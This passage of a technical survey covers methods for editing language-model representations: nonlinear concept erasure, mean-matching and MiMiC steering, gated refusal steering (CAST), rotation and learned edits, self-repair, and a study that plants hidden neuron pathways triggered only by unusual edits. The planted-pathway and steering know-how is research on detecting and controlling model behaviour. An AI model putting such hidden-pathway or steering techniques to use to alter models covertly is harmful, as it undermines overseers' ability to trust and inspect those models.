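Without a guarantee, researchers can train nonlinear probes, erase the information those probes detect, and test whether new probes detect any more. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, also restrict where the edits can move a representation. They assume that the representations of natural text lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the whole space, and they expect edits along the surface to do less damage than edits that leave it. Each round of their method edits a representation $x$ as follows.

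1. Find the nearest unedited representations of natural text and run PCA on them. The leading components approximate the surface near $x$.
2. Take a small neural network trained to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which its prediction at $x$ changes fastest. Keep only the part of this direction that lies along the surface, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Call the result, scaled to length 1, $u$.
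3. Replace $x$ with $x - \lambda\,(u\cdot x)\,u$, choosing $\lambda$ so that $x$ moves no further than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

A newly trained probe replaces the old one every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose others. The variant MANCE⁺ applies LEACE first. MANCE⁺⁺ also removes the two directions in which the two classes differ most in spread, since LEACE only equalises their means.

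Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. Of these, 39 combined 13 language models with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and 80 involved attributes of faces in photographs. In each setting they chose other concepts to protect, such as profession when erasing gender, and limited how far probe accuracy on these could fall. The table covers the language settings. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus that of always guessing the most common label, in percentage points. "At chance" is the number of settings with leakage within half a point of zero, out of those where the method stayed within the limit on protected concepts. IGBP and Obliviator are earlier nonlinear methods.

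| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | At chance | Leakage, 3-point budget | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE⁺ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 1.0 | 25 of 39 |
| MANCE⁺⁺ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |
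| MANCE⁺⁺ without the surface | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and 18 points remain after it is applied. The amount that remains depends on the concept. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, while gender, which correlates with profession, was the hardest concept to remove. With a budget of 5 points, MANCE⁺⁺ brought gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none. Correlation also mattered for the photographs. When the protected attributes were those most correlated with the target, MANCE⁺⁺ stayed within a 1-point budget for only 19 of 40 attributes.

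Avitan and colleagues attribute these gains to the surface restriction, because leakage was much higher without it. However, the version without it also replaced the individually limited steps with one fixed multiplier for every text, so either change could explain the difference. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain. The table above lists it as within budget in all 39 settings, but another table in the paper counts only 13 and reports zero leakage for it. The scores may also overstate the performance of every iterative method, because each setting's score comes from the round that leaked least, apparently judged on the same test data.

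The low leakage figures come from one kind of probe, a small network with 128 hidden units, and a stronger probe might recover more of the concept. Both leakage and damage are probe accuracies on edited vectors from each model's middle layer, so they do not measure how well the model would write if it continued from those vectors. MANCE also takes about eight minutes to erase gender on a current graphics processor, while LEACE takes a few seconds.

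## Shifting representations toward a target instead of erasing

Erasure is the right goal when a model should ignore a concept, such as gender when guessing someone's job. It doesn't suit toxicity, because the model should still recognise toxic text while writing harmless text. Singh and colleagues note that a model whose representations no longer distinguish the two might even write toxic text more often. Controlling toxicity therefore requires moving representations toward those of harmless text.

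Suppose toxic and harmless texts are equally common, and one coordinate measures toxicity, averaging 2 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones. Projecting the coordinate out and restoring the overall average puts every text at 1, which moves the harmless texts halfway to the toxic average as well as moving the toxic texts halfway to the harmless one. Setting the coordinate to 0 would work here only because the harmless average happens to be 0. Subtracting 2 from the toxic texts alone gives both groups the harmless average. Singh and colleagues warn that erasure could increase toxicity, but they have not shown that it does, because their main toxicity results include no erased model for comparison.

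### Matching the means

Singh and colleagues define a steering function as an edit that changes only texts with the source concept, here toxicity, and leaves texts with the target concept alone:

$$s(h) = \begin{cases} Wh + b & \text{if the text has the source concept,}\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The edit that gives the source group the same mean as the target group with the least mean squared change adds the difference of class means, $\mu_t - \mu_s$, to every source representation, where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the source and target means.

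Among edits that move the source mean $\mu_s$ to the target mean $\mu_t$, adding $\mu_t-\mu_s$ to every source representation gives the smallest average squared change. Singh and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to prove this for affine edits, but a shorter argument covers every edit. Let $\Delta$ be the change to a source representation. The average of $\Delta$ must equal $\mu_t-\mu_s$, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $\|\Delta\|^2$ is at least $\|\mu_t-\mu_s\|^2$. The constant shift reaches this bound because $\Delta$ equals $\mu_t-\mu_s$ for every representation.

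Giving the two groups equal means also makes the concept linearly guarded, so a linear probe can no longer tell the edited toxic texts from the harmless ones. Oracle LEACE achieves this with half the mean squared change when the groups are equally common, because it moves each group halfway toward the other. Mean matching changes the representations more, but it lets the user choose where they end up.

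Researchers were adding such vectors, called steering vectors, before anyone had proved that the shift was optimal. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes a study by Lucchetti and Guha of models that predict the type of a variable in a program. They paired programs that a model predicted correctly with equivalent versions in which a change, such as a new variable name, made the prediction wrong. They averaged the differences between the paired representations at the last token and added the result to the representations of other mispredicted programs. This corrected many of the errors. Vectors computed from Python code also corrected errors in TypeScript.

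The other example is inference-time intervention, by Li and colleagues, which applies the shift to attention heads. The method first uses linear probes to find the heads whose outputs best separate true from false statements, then shifts those outputs along a direction associated with true statements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

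### Matching the spread as well

Mean matching moves every toxic text by the same amount, so the toxic texts stay as spread out as before. In the example, suppose the toxic texts have variance 4 and the harmless ones variance 1. A toxic text at 4 is one standard deviation above the toxic average. Mean matching moves it to 2, which is two standard deviations above the harmless average. If both groups are normally distributed, about 32% of the shifted toxic texts lie more than 2 away from zero, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. A nonlinear probe could use this difference to tell the two groups apart.

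Singh and colleagues' second result adds the requirement that the covariances match too. The smallest affine edit that satisfies both conditions is

$$h' = \mu_t + W(h-\mu_s), \qquad W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target representations. They call it MiMiC, for minimally modified counterfactuals. In one dimension, $W$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations, here $1/2$. The text at 4 therefore moves to $0 + \tfrac12(4-2) = 1$, one standard deviation above the harmless average. The mean squared change to the toxic texts is 5, compared with 4 for the plain shift.

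In more dimensions, many matrices would give the source representations the target covariance. For example, if both groups have the identity matrix as their covariance, any rotation about the mean preserves it, even one that moves every representation to the opposite side of the mean and scrambles everything else it encodes. MiMiC's formula gives $W=I$ in this case, so the edit reduces to the plain shift.

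MiMiC's formula also appears in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving its mass as little as possible. In 1984, Knott and Smith published the result that, when both distributions are Gaussian, this formula gives the map that moves points the smallest mean squared distance. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so in that case the edited representations of toxic texts have exactly the same distribution as those of harmless texts. Real representations are not exactly Gaussian, and MiMiC leaves any differences that the mean and covariance don't capture.

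Matching covariances also partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's objection that representations can cluster by gender even when no linear probe detects it. After the plain shift in the example, the average squared distance is 2 between two harmless texts and 5 between a harmless text and a toxic one. After MiMiC, both are 2. Singh and colleagues prove that MiMiC makes these averages equal for any distributions. Small clusters could still exist when the averages are equal, so the researchers also checked the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 biographies. About 52% of the neighbours had the same gender label, which is what chance would give, since 52% of the biographies were of men. Mean matching lowered this share less.

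### Results on biographies and toxic text

In the first of these experiments, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network, which was 96.8% accurate, to identify men's biographies, then moved the representations of those biographies toward those of women's. They then trained a linear classifier to choose among 28 professions, as in the studies of erasure. The gap in the table is the typical difference between men and women in the rate of correct predictions.

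| Edit | BERT: gap | Accuracy | GPT-2: gap | Accuracy | Llama2-7b: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

Mean matching and LEACE give similar results, as one might expect, since both equalise only the means. On BERT and Llama2-7b they barely reduce the gap, which fits the finding in *LEACE* that refitting the classifier brings much of it back. MiMiC reduces the gap more, and its improvement remains after refitting, but accuracy falls by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because MiMiC, like LEACE, doesn't match men and women within each profession.

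MiMiC had little advantage over mean matching in a second experiment, in which Singh and colleagues classified tweets in African-American English and Standard American English as positive or negative. As they made one dialect more common among the positive tweets, the gap between the classifier's error rates for the two dialects grew. After steering one dialect toward the other with either method, the gap no longer depended on this imbalance. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, steering lowered accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive, accuracy after steering was 63.5%.

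The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 large, already an old model in 2024. Singh and colleagues estimated the means and covariances from the last-token representations of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They then edited the last hidden representation at every step while the model continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 times each. They scored the continuations for toxicity with an automatic classifier and measured their perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2.

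| Method | Average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |

DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text, and MiMiC matches its toxicity probability without that training. DExperts adjusts the next-token probabilities using two separately trained models, one for toxic and one for non-toxic text, and it achieved lower toxicity and perplexity than MiMiC. In this experiment, the advantage of steering was that it took little compute.

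Singh and colleagues suggest that the result was weaker because the edit is linear and because they fitted it on the last tokens of complete comments but applied it to every token as the model wrote. The choice of layer may also matter. Mean matching adds a constant vector to the last hidden representation, which raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the text is about.

### Choosing the strength

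Most later work keeps the difference of means as the direction $v$ but makes the length of the step adjustable:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $v=\mu_t-\mu_s$, this is mean matching. A shift that only equalises the averages at one layer may be too small to change what the model writes, and a larger $\alpha$ addresses this. In the example, $\alpha=2$ would move the average toxic text to −2, well past the harmless average. The edit is then no longer minimal, and it no longer guards the concept because a linear probe can detect the overshoot.

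The coefficient has to be found by trial and error. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for every concept, chose the best on half of their test instructions and measured its effect on the other half. For every steering method, a larger coefficient made the responses less relevant to the instruction. In earlier layers, the target concept appeared more as the coefficient increased, then less as it increased further. A setting that works for one concept, layer or model often fails for another, partly because the vectors differ in length.

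A fixed step also pushes representations that are already far along the direction even further. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) limits this by keeping the component along $v$ between 0 and 40. With a step of 10, a token whose component is 20 moves to 30, but a token at 38 moves only to 40.

### Deciding when to act

Adding $\alpha v$ to every representation also changes texts that needed no change. A gate $g(h)$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the step each representation receives. *GAPS* (2026) uses this to describe a whole group of methods, which have the form

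$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v.$$

Singh and colleagues' steering functions need a rule for deciding when to edit, because the model has no label for the text it is writing. In the toxicity experiment, they edited a representation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one, which worked better than using trained classifiers. In the one-dimensional example, this rule edits everything above 1. If the groups are normally distributed, it misses about 31% of the toxic texts and edits about 16% of the harmless ones. The proof that the means match assumes perfect labels, so it doesn't apply when this rule chooses what to edit.

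Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted a model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Adding a refusal vector everywhere made the small chat model Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B decline even to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector $c$, the condition vector, to recognise the requests that should trigger refusal:

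$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the projection of $h$ onto $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity. With the gate in place, the model answered the question about the euro, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

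Lee, Padhi and colleagues built the refusal vector from 10,000 pairs, made by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an agreement. For the condition vector, they paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless ones, then searched for the layer and the threshold $\theta$ that best separated the two kinds of prompt. Once the condition is met, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step, so a false alarm affects the whole response. Users can also combine conditions, for example to refuse requests that involve either adult content or social stereotypes.

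The similarity in CAST's formula simplifies to the absolute value of the cosine between the representation $h$ and the condition vector $c$. A representation that points opposite to $c$ therefore scores as high as one that points along it. The threshold can separate the two groups of prompts only if their cosines with $c$ differ in absolute value.

DSAS, a gate described in *GAPS*, strengthens the edit as the output of a probe for the undesired behaviour rises, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. *GAPS* itself gives every neuron its own gate, which opens only when the neuron's current value is more likely under the undesired concept than under the desired one. One of the signals in *Right Token, Right Time* is averaged over roughly the last five tokens, which makes a single unusual token less likely to trigger the edit.

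*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains the gate, so there is no need to search for a layer and a coefficient by hand. It adds a fixed direction at every layer, multiplied by a gate, which is a linear function of the current representation plus a constant. Training adjusts only the gates, to make the model more likely to produce example responses with the desired property.

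### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector with a fixed coefficient changes a representation's direction and length by amounts that depend on its original length. For example, if the concept's direction is $s=(1,0)$, adding $5s$ to the perpendicular representation $(0,5)$ gives $(5,5)$, which is 41% longer and has a cosine of 0.71 with $s$. Adding $5s$ to $(0,20)$ gives $(5,20)$, which is only 3% longer and has a cosine of 0.24 with $s$.

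Spherical steering instead turns the representation until its cosine with $s$ reaches a chosen value $\gamma$, and keeps its length:

$$h' = \|h\|\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;u\right),$$

where $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, of the part of $h$ that is perpendicular to $s$. With $\gamma=0.6$, the two representations become $(3,4)$ and $(12,16)$. Both now have the same cosine with $s$, and their lengths are still 5 and 20.

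*Angular Steering* (2025) steers a representation by choosing its angle of rotation, and shows that earlier edits are special cases of this method when length is held fixed. Deleting a direction rotates the representation to 90 degrees from it, while adding the direction rotates the representation toward it without fully reaching it. The paper argues that direction matters more than length because a layer rescales its input before using it.

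*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity is mostly in a representation's direction rather than its length. Across seven language models and four datasets, linear probes did almost as well on representations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance.

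An edit may work better if it also changes the representation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the rotated representation by $\beta$, which changes its length but not its angle. At $\gamma = 0.7$, their strongest setting, $\beta = 1.2$ gave the lowest perplexity in every test, and modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little effect on the target concept. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best value may be higher.

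They suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for the rest of the content, and the formula supports this. A representation that starts out perpendicular to $s$ keeps only 71% of its perpendicular part when it rotates to $\gamma=0.7$. With $\beta=1.2$ it keeps 86%, and with plain addition it keeps all of it. Rotation gives better control over the concept's strength, but partly by shrinking the rest of the representation.

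*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) combines rotation with the idea behind MiMiC. Its method moves representations along the surface of a sphere, from the distribution of undesired behaviour to that of desired behaviour, then restores their original lengths. The paper justifies using a sphere by showing that lengths at a given layer are nearly constant in the four models it studies. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths were roughly constant at middle and later layers in Llama and Qwen, but varied much more in Gemma.

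Using the same target $\gamma$ for every token again edits text that needs no edit, because tokens unrelated to the concept have to rotate furthest. Researchers have responded in nearly opposite ways. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) scales the target by how closely each token already aligns with the direction, so the tokens that express the concept most are edited most. The version of spherical steering by You and colleagues, as *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, rotates a representation only when it leans far enough toward the opposite of the target. The first rule seems better suited to strengthening a concept where it is relevant, and the second to correcting text that leans toward the opposite of the target.

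### Learning the edit

All of these methods can take their direction from averages of representations, without checking how it affects the model's output. Tigges and colleagues found that such a direction changed the model's sentiment verdict on far fewer real reviews than one trained on the output with distributed alignment search (DAS). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, likewise found that learned edits tend to balance intended effects and side effects better.

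*ReFT* (2024) turns DAS into a method of control. Instead of swapping in values from another prompt, low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning (LoReFT) fills a subspace with values computed from the representation itself:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The edit replaces the current coordinates of $h$ in that subspace, $Rh$, with $Wh+b$. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ to make the desired responses more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

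With $r=1$, $R$ and $W$ are single rows, and several earlier edits are special cases of LoReFT. If $W=0$, LoReFT sets the component along $R$ to the constant $b$, which is the same as projecting that component out and adding back a chosen value. If $W=R$, it adds $b$ times the direction to every representation, as a steering vector does. In the one-dimensional toxicity example, $W=\tfrac12R$ and $b=-1$ give MiMiC, which moves 4 to 1. But MiMiC is the smallest edit that meets a stated condition, whereas LoReFT's training objective depends only on the model's response, so it doesn't keep the edit small.

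A rank-4 edit of a representation with 4,096 dimensions has about 33,000 trainable numbers, eight times as many as a steering vector but still few for fine-tuning. LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that makes small changes to a model's weights. LoReFT edits the representations of only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the added computation doesn't grow with the length of the text. A simpler variant, DiReFT, leaves out the subtraction of $Rh$ and doesn't require perpendicular directions. It trains faster but performs slightly worse.

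AxBench introduced a rank-one method, ReFT-r1, that learns to detect a concept and to steer toward it with the same vector $w$. Its purpose is to avoid a mismatch in which a direction reads the concept well but changes the output little, as often happens with probes. The detection score of token $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_i)$, and during training the edit is

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\textstyle\sum_{j\in \text{top }k}\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_j)\Big)\,w.$$

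If four tokens have scores of 0, 1, 5 and 3 and $k=2$, every token receives $4w$. The loss rewards the desired response and penalises scores outside the top $k$, so the detector fires on only a few tokens. After training, Wu and colleagues steer by adding $\alpha w$ to every token, with a constant $\alpha$.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, argue that treating tokens alike is itself a flaw, because a prompt doesn't affect them equally. They had a model write responses under an instruction such as one to be sycophantic, then fed it the same responses without the instruction. Subtracting one set of representations from the other shows what the instruction had added at each token. It added a great deal at some tokens and almost nothing at others. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), learns to predict the amount from the representation:

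$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,z.$$

The direction $z$ and the detector $w$ are separate vectors here. A token's representation does not change when $w\cdot h+b$ is negative. Training either minimises the squared difference between the model's representations and those the instruction produced, at the edited layer and all later ones, or makes the response more likely. Heyman and Vandeputte keep only responses in which the instruction worked, so PSR can in principle outperform the prompt it imitates.

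To isolate the effect of varying the strength, they also trained constant vectors in the same way. On Llama-3.2-3B, with coherence held equal, edits at one layer gave a trait score of 79.3 with a constant vector and 91.1 with PSR. Edits at every layer gave 98.9 with constant vectors and 98.6 with PSR. Varying the strength by token therefore matters mainly when the edit acts at only one layer.

PSR still assumes that an instruction moves every representation along one direction. For several kinds of formatting instruction, training barely reduced the difference from the prompted representations, which suggests that the assumption fails there. PSR also learns only one direction for each type of instruction, so it cannot capture details that vary within a type, such as whether to write two sections or three.

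## How an edit spreads through the rest of the model

The formulas for ablation, erasure and steering determine the representation immediately after the edit. The model's output also depends on the later layers, which can rescale the edit, cancel part of it or make up for what it removed. An edit can also give those layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

### One edit, layer by layer

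Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream after layer 10. Later layers only add to the stream, so $\delta$ remains in the sum up to the last layer. But those layers compute their outputs from the edited stream, so what they add changes too.

Each layer first normalises its input. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2},$$

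where $G$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. Since $\sigma(z)$ is proportional to the length of $z$, only the relative size of the edit matters. If $h$ has length 10 and $\delta$ is perpendicular to it with the same length, the sum has length 14.1, and the layer receives the original content at 71% of its former strength. If $\delta$ is three times as long, this falls to 32%. A strong steering vector therefore weakens everything else in the representation, even content at right angles to it. Deleting a direction shortens the vector and strengthens the rest.

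A small edit $\delta$ changes the layer's output by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. The total edit after the layer is then $\delta + J\delta$. If $J\delta = -\delta$, the layer cancels the edit, and if $J\delta = 0.5\,\delta$, the layer enlarges it to $1.5\,\delta$.

Cancellation is common even in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs, which means each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this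 way, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Phi.

To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's contribution before the second received it. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the cosine positive, meaning the second layer added some of what was missing. Along the directions in which the first layer contributed most, the second layer's response tended to be either close to −1 (full cancellation) or around 0.5 (reinforcement). These numbers measure only the response along the same direction, so a layer that cancels an edit may also write something new in other directions.

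This could explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, such as ten times the normal maximum in the Golden Gate Bridge example. The cancellation began to weaken once the first layer's contribution had more than doubled. However, the experiment rescaled vectors that the model itself had produced, and later layers may respond differently to a steering vector added from outside.

### From one token to the next

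Attention carries an edit to later positions, because each new token draws on vectors computed from the edited ones. Most steering methods also reapply the edit at each token the model generates. The edit affects which tokens the model picks as well, and those tokens become part of its input.

Small changes in probability therefore accumulate. Suppose an edit raises the chance of an insult from 0.1% to 1% per token. Over 100 tokens, the chance of at least one insult rises from about 10% to about 63% if the tokens are independent. In practice they are not, because once the text contains an insult, even an unedited model is more likely to continue in the same tone. The same feedback can turn a slight tendency to repeat words into a loop.

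An edit's effects are harder to study once it changes a generated token, because the edited and unedited models then process different texts. A difference between their representations may come from the edit itself or from the difference in text. Researchers can separate the two by giving both models the same text, as Heyman and Vandeputte did when they measured what an instruction adds at each token.

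Patrawala and colleagues found about one more pair of neighbouring layers in clear opposition for every additional 1,000 tokens of context. Later layers might therefore cancel more of a steering vector late in a long response than early on, though the study did not test this.

### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components often change their outputs and partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, although much of it may be a by-product of how the model normally works.

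To measure how much later layers compensate for an ablation, researchers compare two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the component and let the later layers respond. *The Hydra Effect* found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, in a model with 7 billion parameters that completed 1,209 factual statements. This is surprising because ablation also deprives later layers of information, which should make the total effect at least as large. At middle layers, the later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost to ablation. The size of the direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance.

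Part of the compensation came from other attention layers. After the researchers ablated the attention at layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the MLP has stopped subtracting, not because a backup has taken over. The model compensated in these ways even though it had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

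Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on general text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on average. They included heads in the last layer, where no attention or MLP layer follows to compensate.

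In that case the compensation comes from the final normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after ablation, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it shortens the final vector by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The remaining 14.5 is scaled up to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Zero ablation tends to shorten the vector most, and it can even raise the right token's logit when the removed head supported that token.

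A few neurons often account for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved and the amount of repair vary from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the repair exceeds the head's original effect, and the model predicts better without the head.

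Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose head A adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and later components restore 0.3 of that after ablation, while head B adds 0.3 with no repair. Ablation gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.3, although A contributes more when the model runs normally. Rushing and Nanda think this does limited harm to the search for circuits, because the most important components usually score well above the rest, but it can put borderline components on the wrong side of the cut-off. The problem is more serious for control, because an engineer who deletes A to suppress a behaviour removes less than half of A's contribution to it.

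Self-repair has no settled explanation. One proposal is that each layer refines a running guess at the next token. If the head that usually performs a step is missing, the signal that the step is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. In support of this, backup heads in the task about Mary and John began copying the name when researchers gave them the input that the primary heads normally receive. But heads that perform very basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state that no real text would produce.

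### Activations outside the normal range

Such states are common. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) first show this geometrically. Suppose the natural representations fill a disc of radius 1, and an edit takes the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$. The result is $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. A similar argument works for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In language models, they found that mean-difference edits, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search (DAS) all moved representations away from the natural distribution.

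An edit's divergence from the model's natural representations is sometimes harmless, for instance when the next weight matrix sends the unnatural part to zero. But an edit can also activate a pathway that ordinary text never activates, and so produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. It can also change behaviour in situations the researcher did not test. Grant and colleagues stress that what counts as harm depends on the claim being made. Both problems matter to someone trying to explain the model, but someone who only wants to control it may care mainly about the second. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by adding a penalty when training the edit, but the penalty did not distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

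To make that distinction testable, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is higher than $u^\top x$ on every test prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all the prompts, and the model answers as before. An edit that pushes $u^\top x$ above $b$ switches the unit on, and the unit then alters the scores of the possible answers. By switching the planted units off again, the researchers could tell exactly which edits had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between "is" and "are".

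On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a hidden pathway usually lay closer to natural representations than edits that worked for the right reason. Distance to the nearest natural representations therefore detected the hidden-pathway edits worse than chance, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Methods such as that of Avitan and colleagues keep each edited vector near natural ones. This may protect other concepts in the vector, but it does not guarantee that later layers will process the vector normally.

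Liu and Chen had more success by looking at the later layers. They recorded the range of each later neuron in normal runs that gave the same answer, reran the edited model with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and just the combination was unusual. A variant that first moved the later activations toward nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in some of these cases, but 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen.

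Edits found by optimisation were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways drove neurons out of range, they dominated 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training cut this share to under 5%. Because the researchers planted the pathways, these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on the "is" and "are" task when DAS was barred from using the directions that normally carry the answer. The true rates could be higher, because the check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within range.

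### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Since later layers transform an edit in these ways, its effects on other behaviours are hard to infer from the steering vector. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these effects systematically. They listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness, use of analogies and strictness in refusing, and built a difference-of-means vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added each vector at a middle layer, at every token of the prompt and response.

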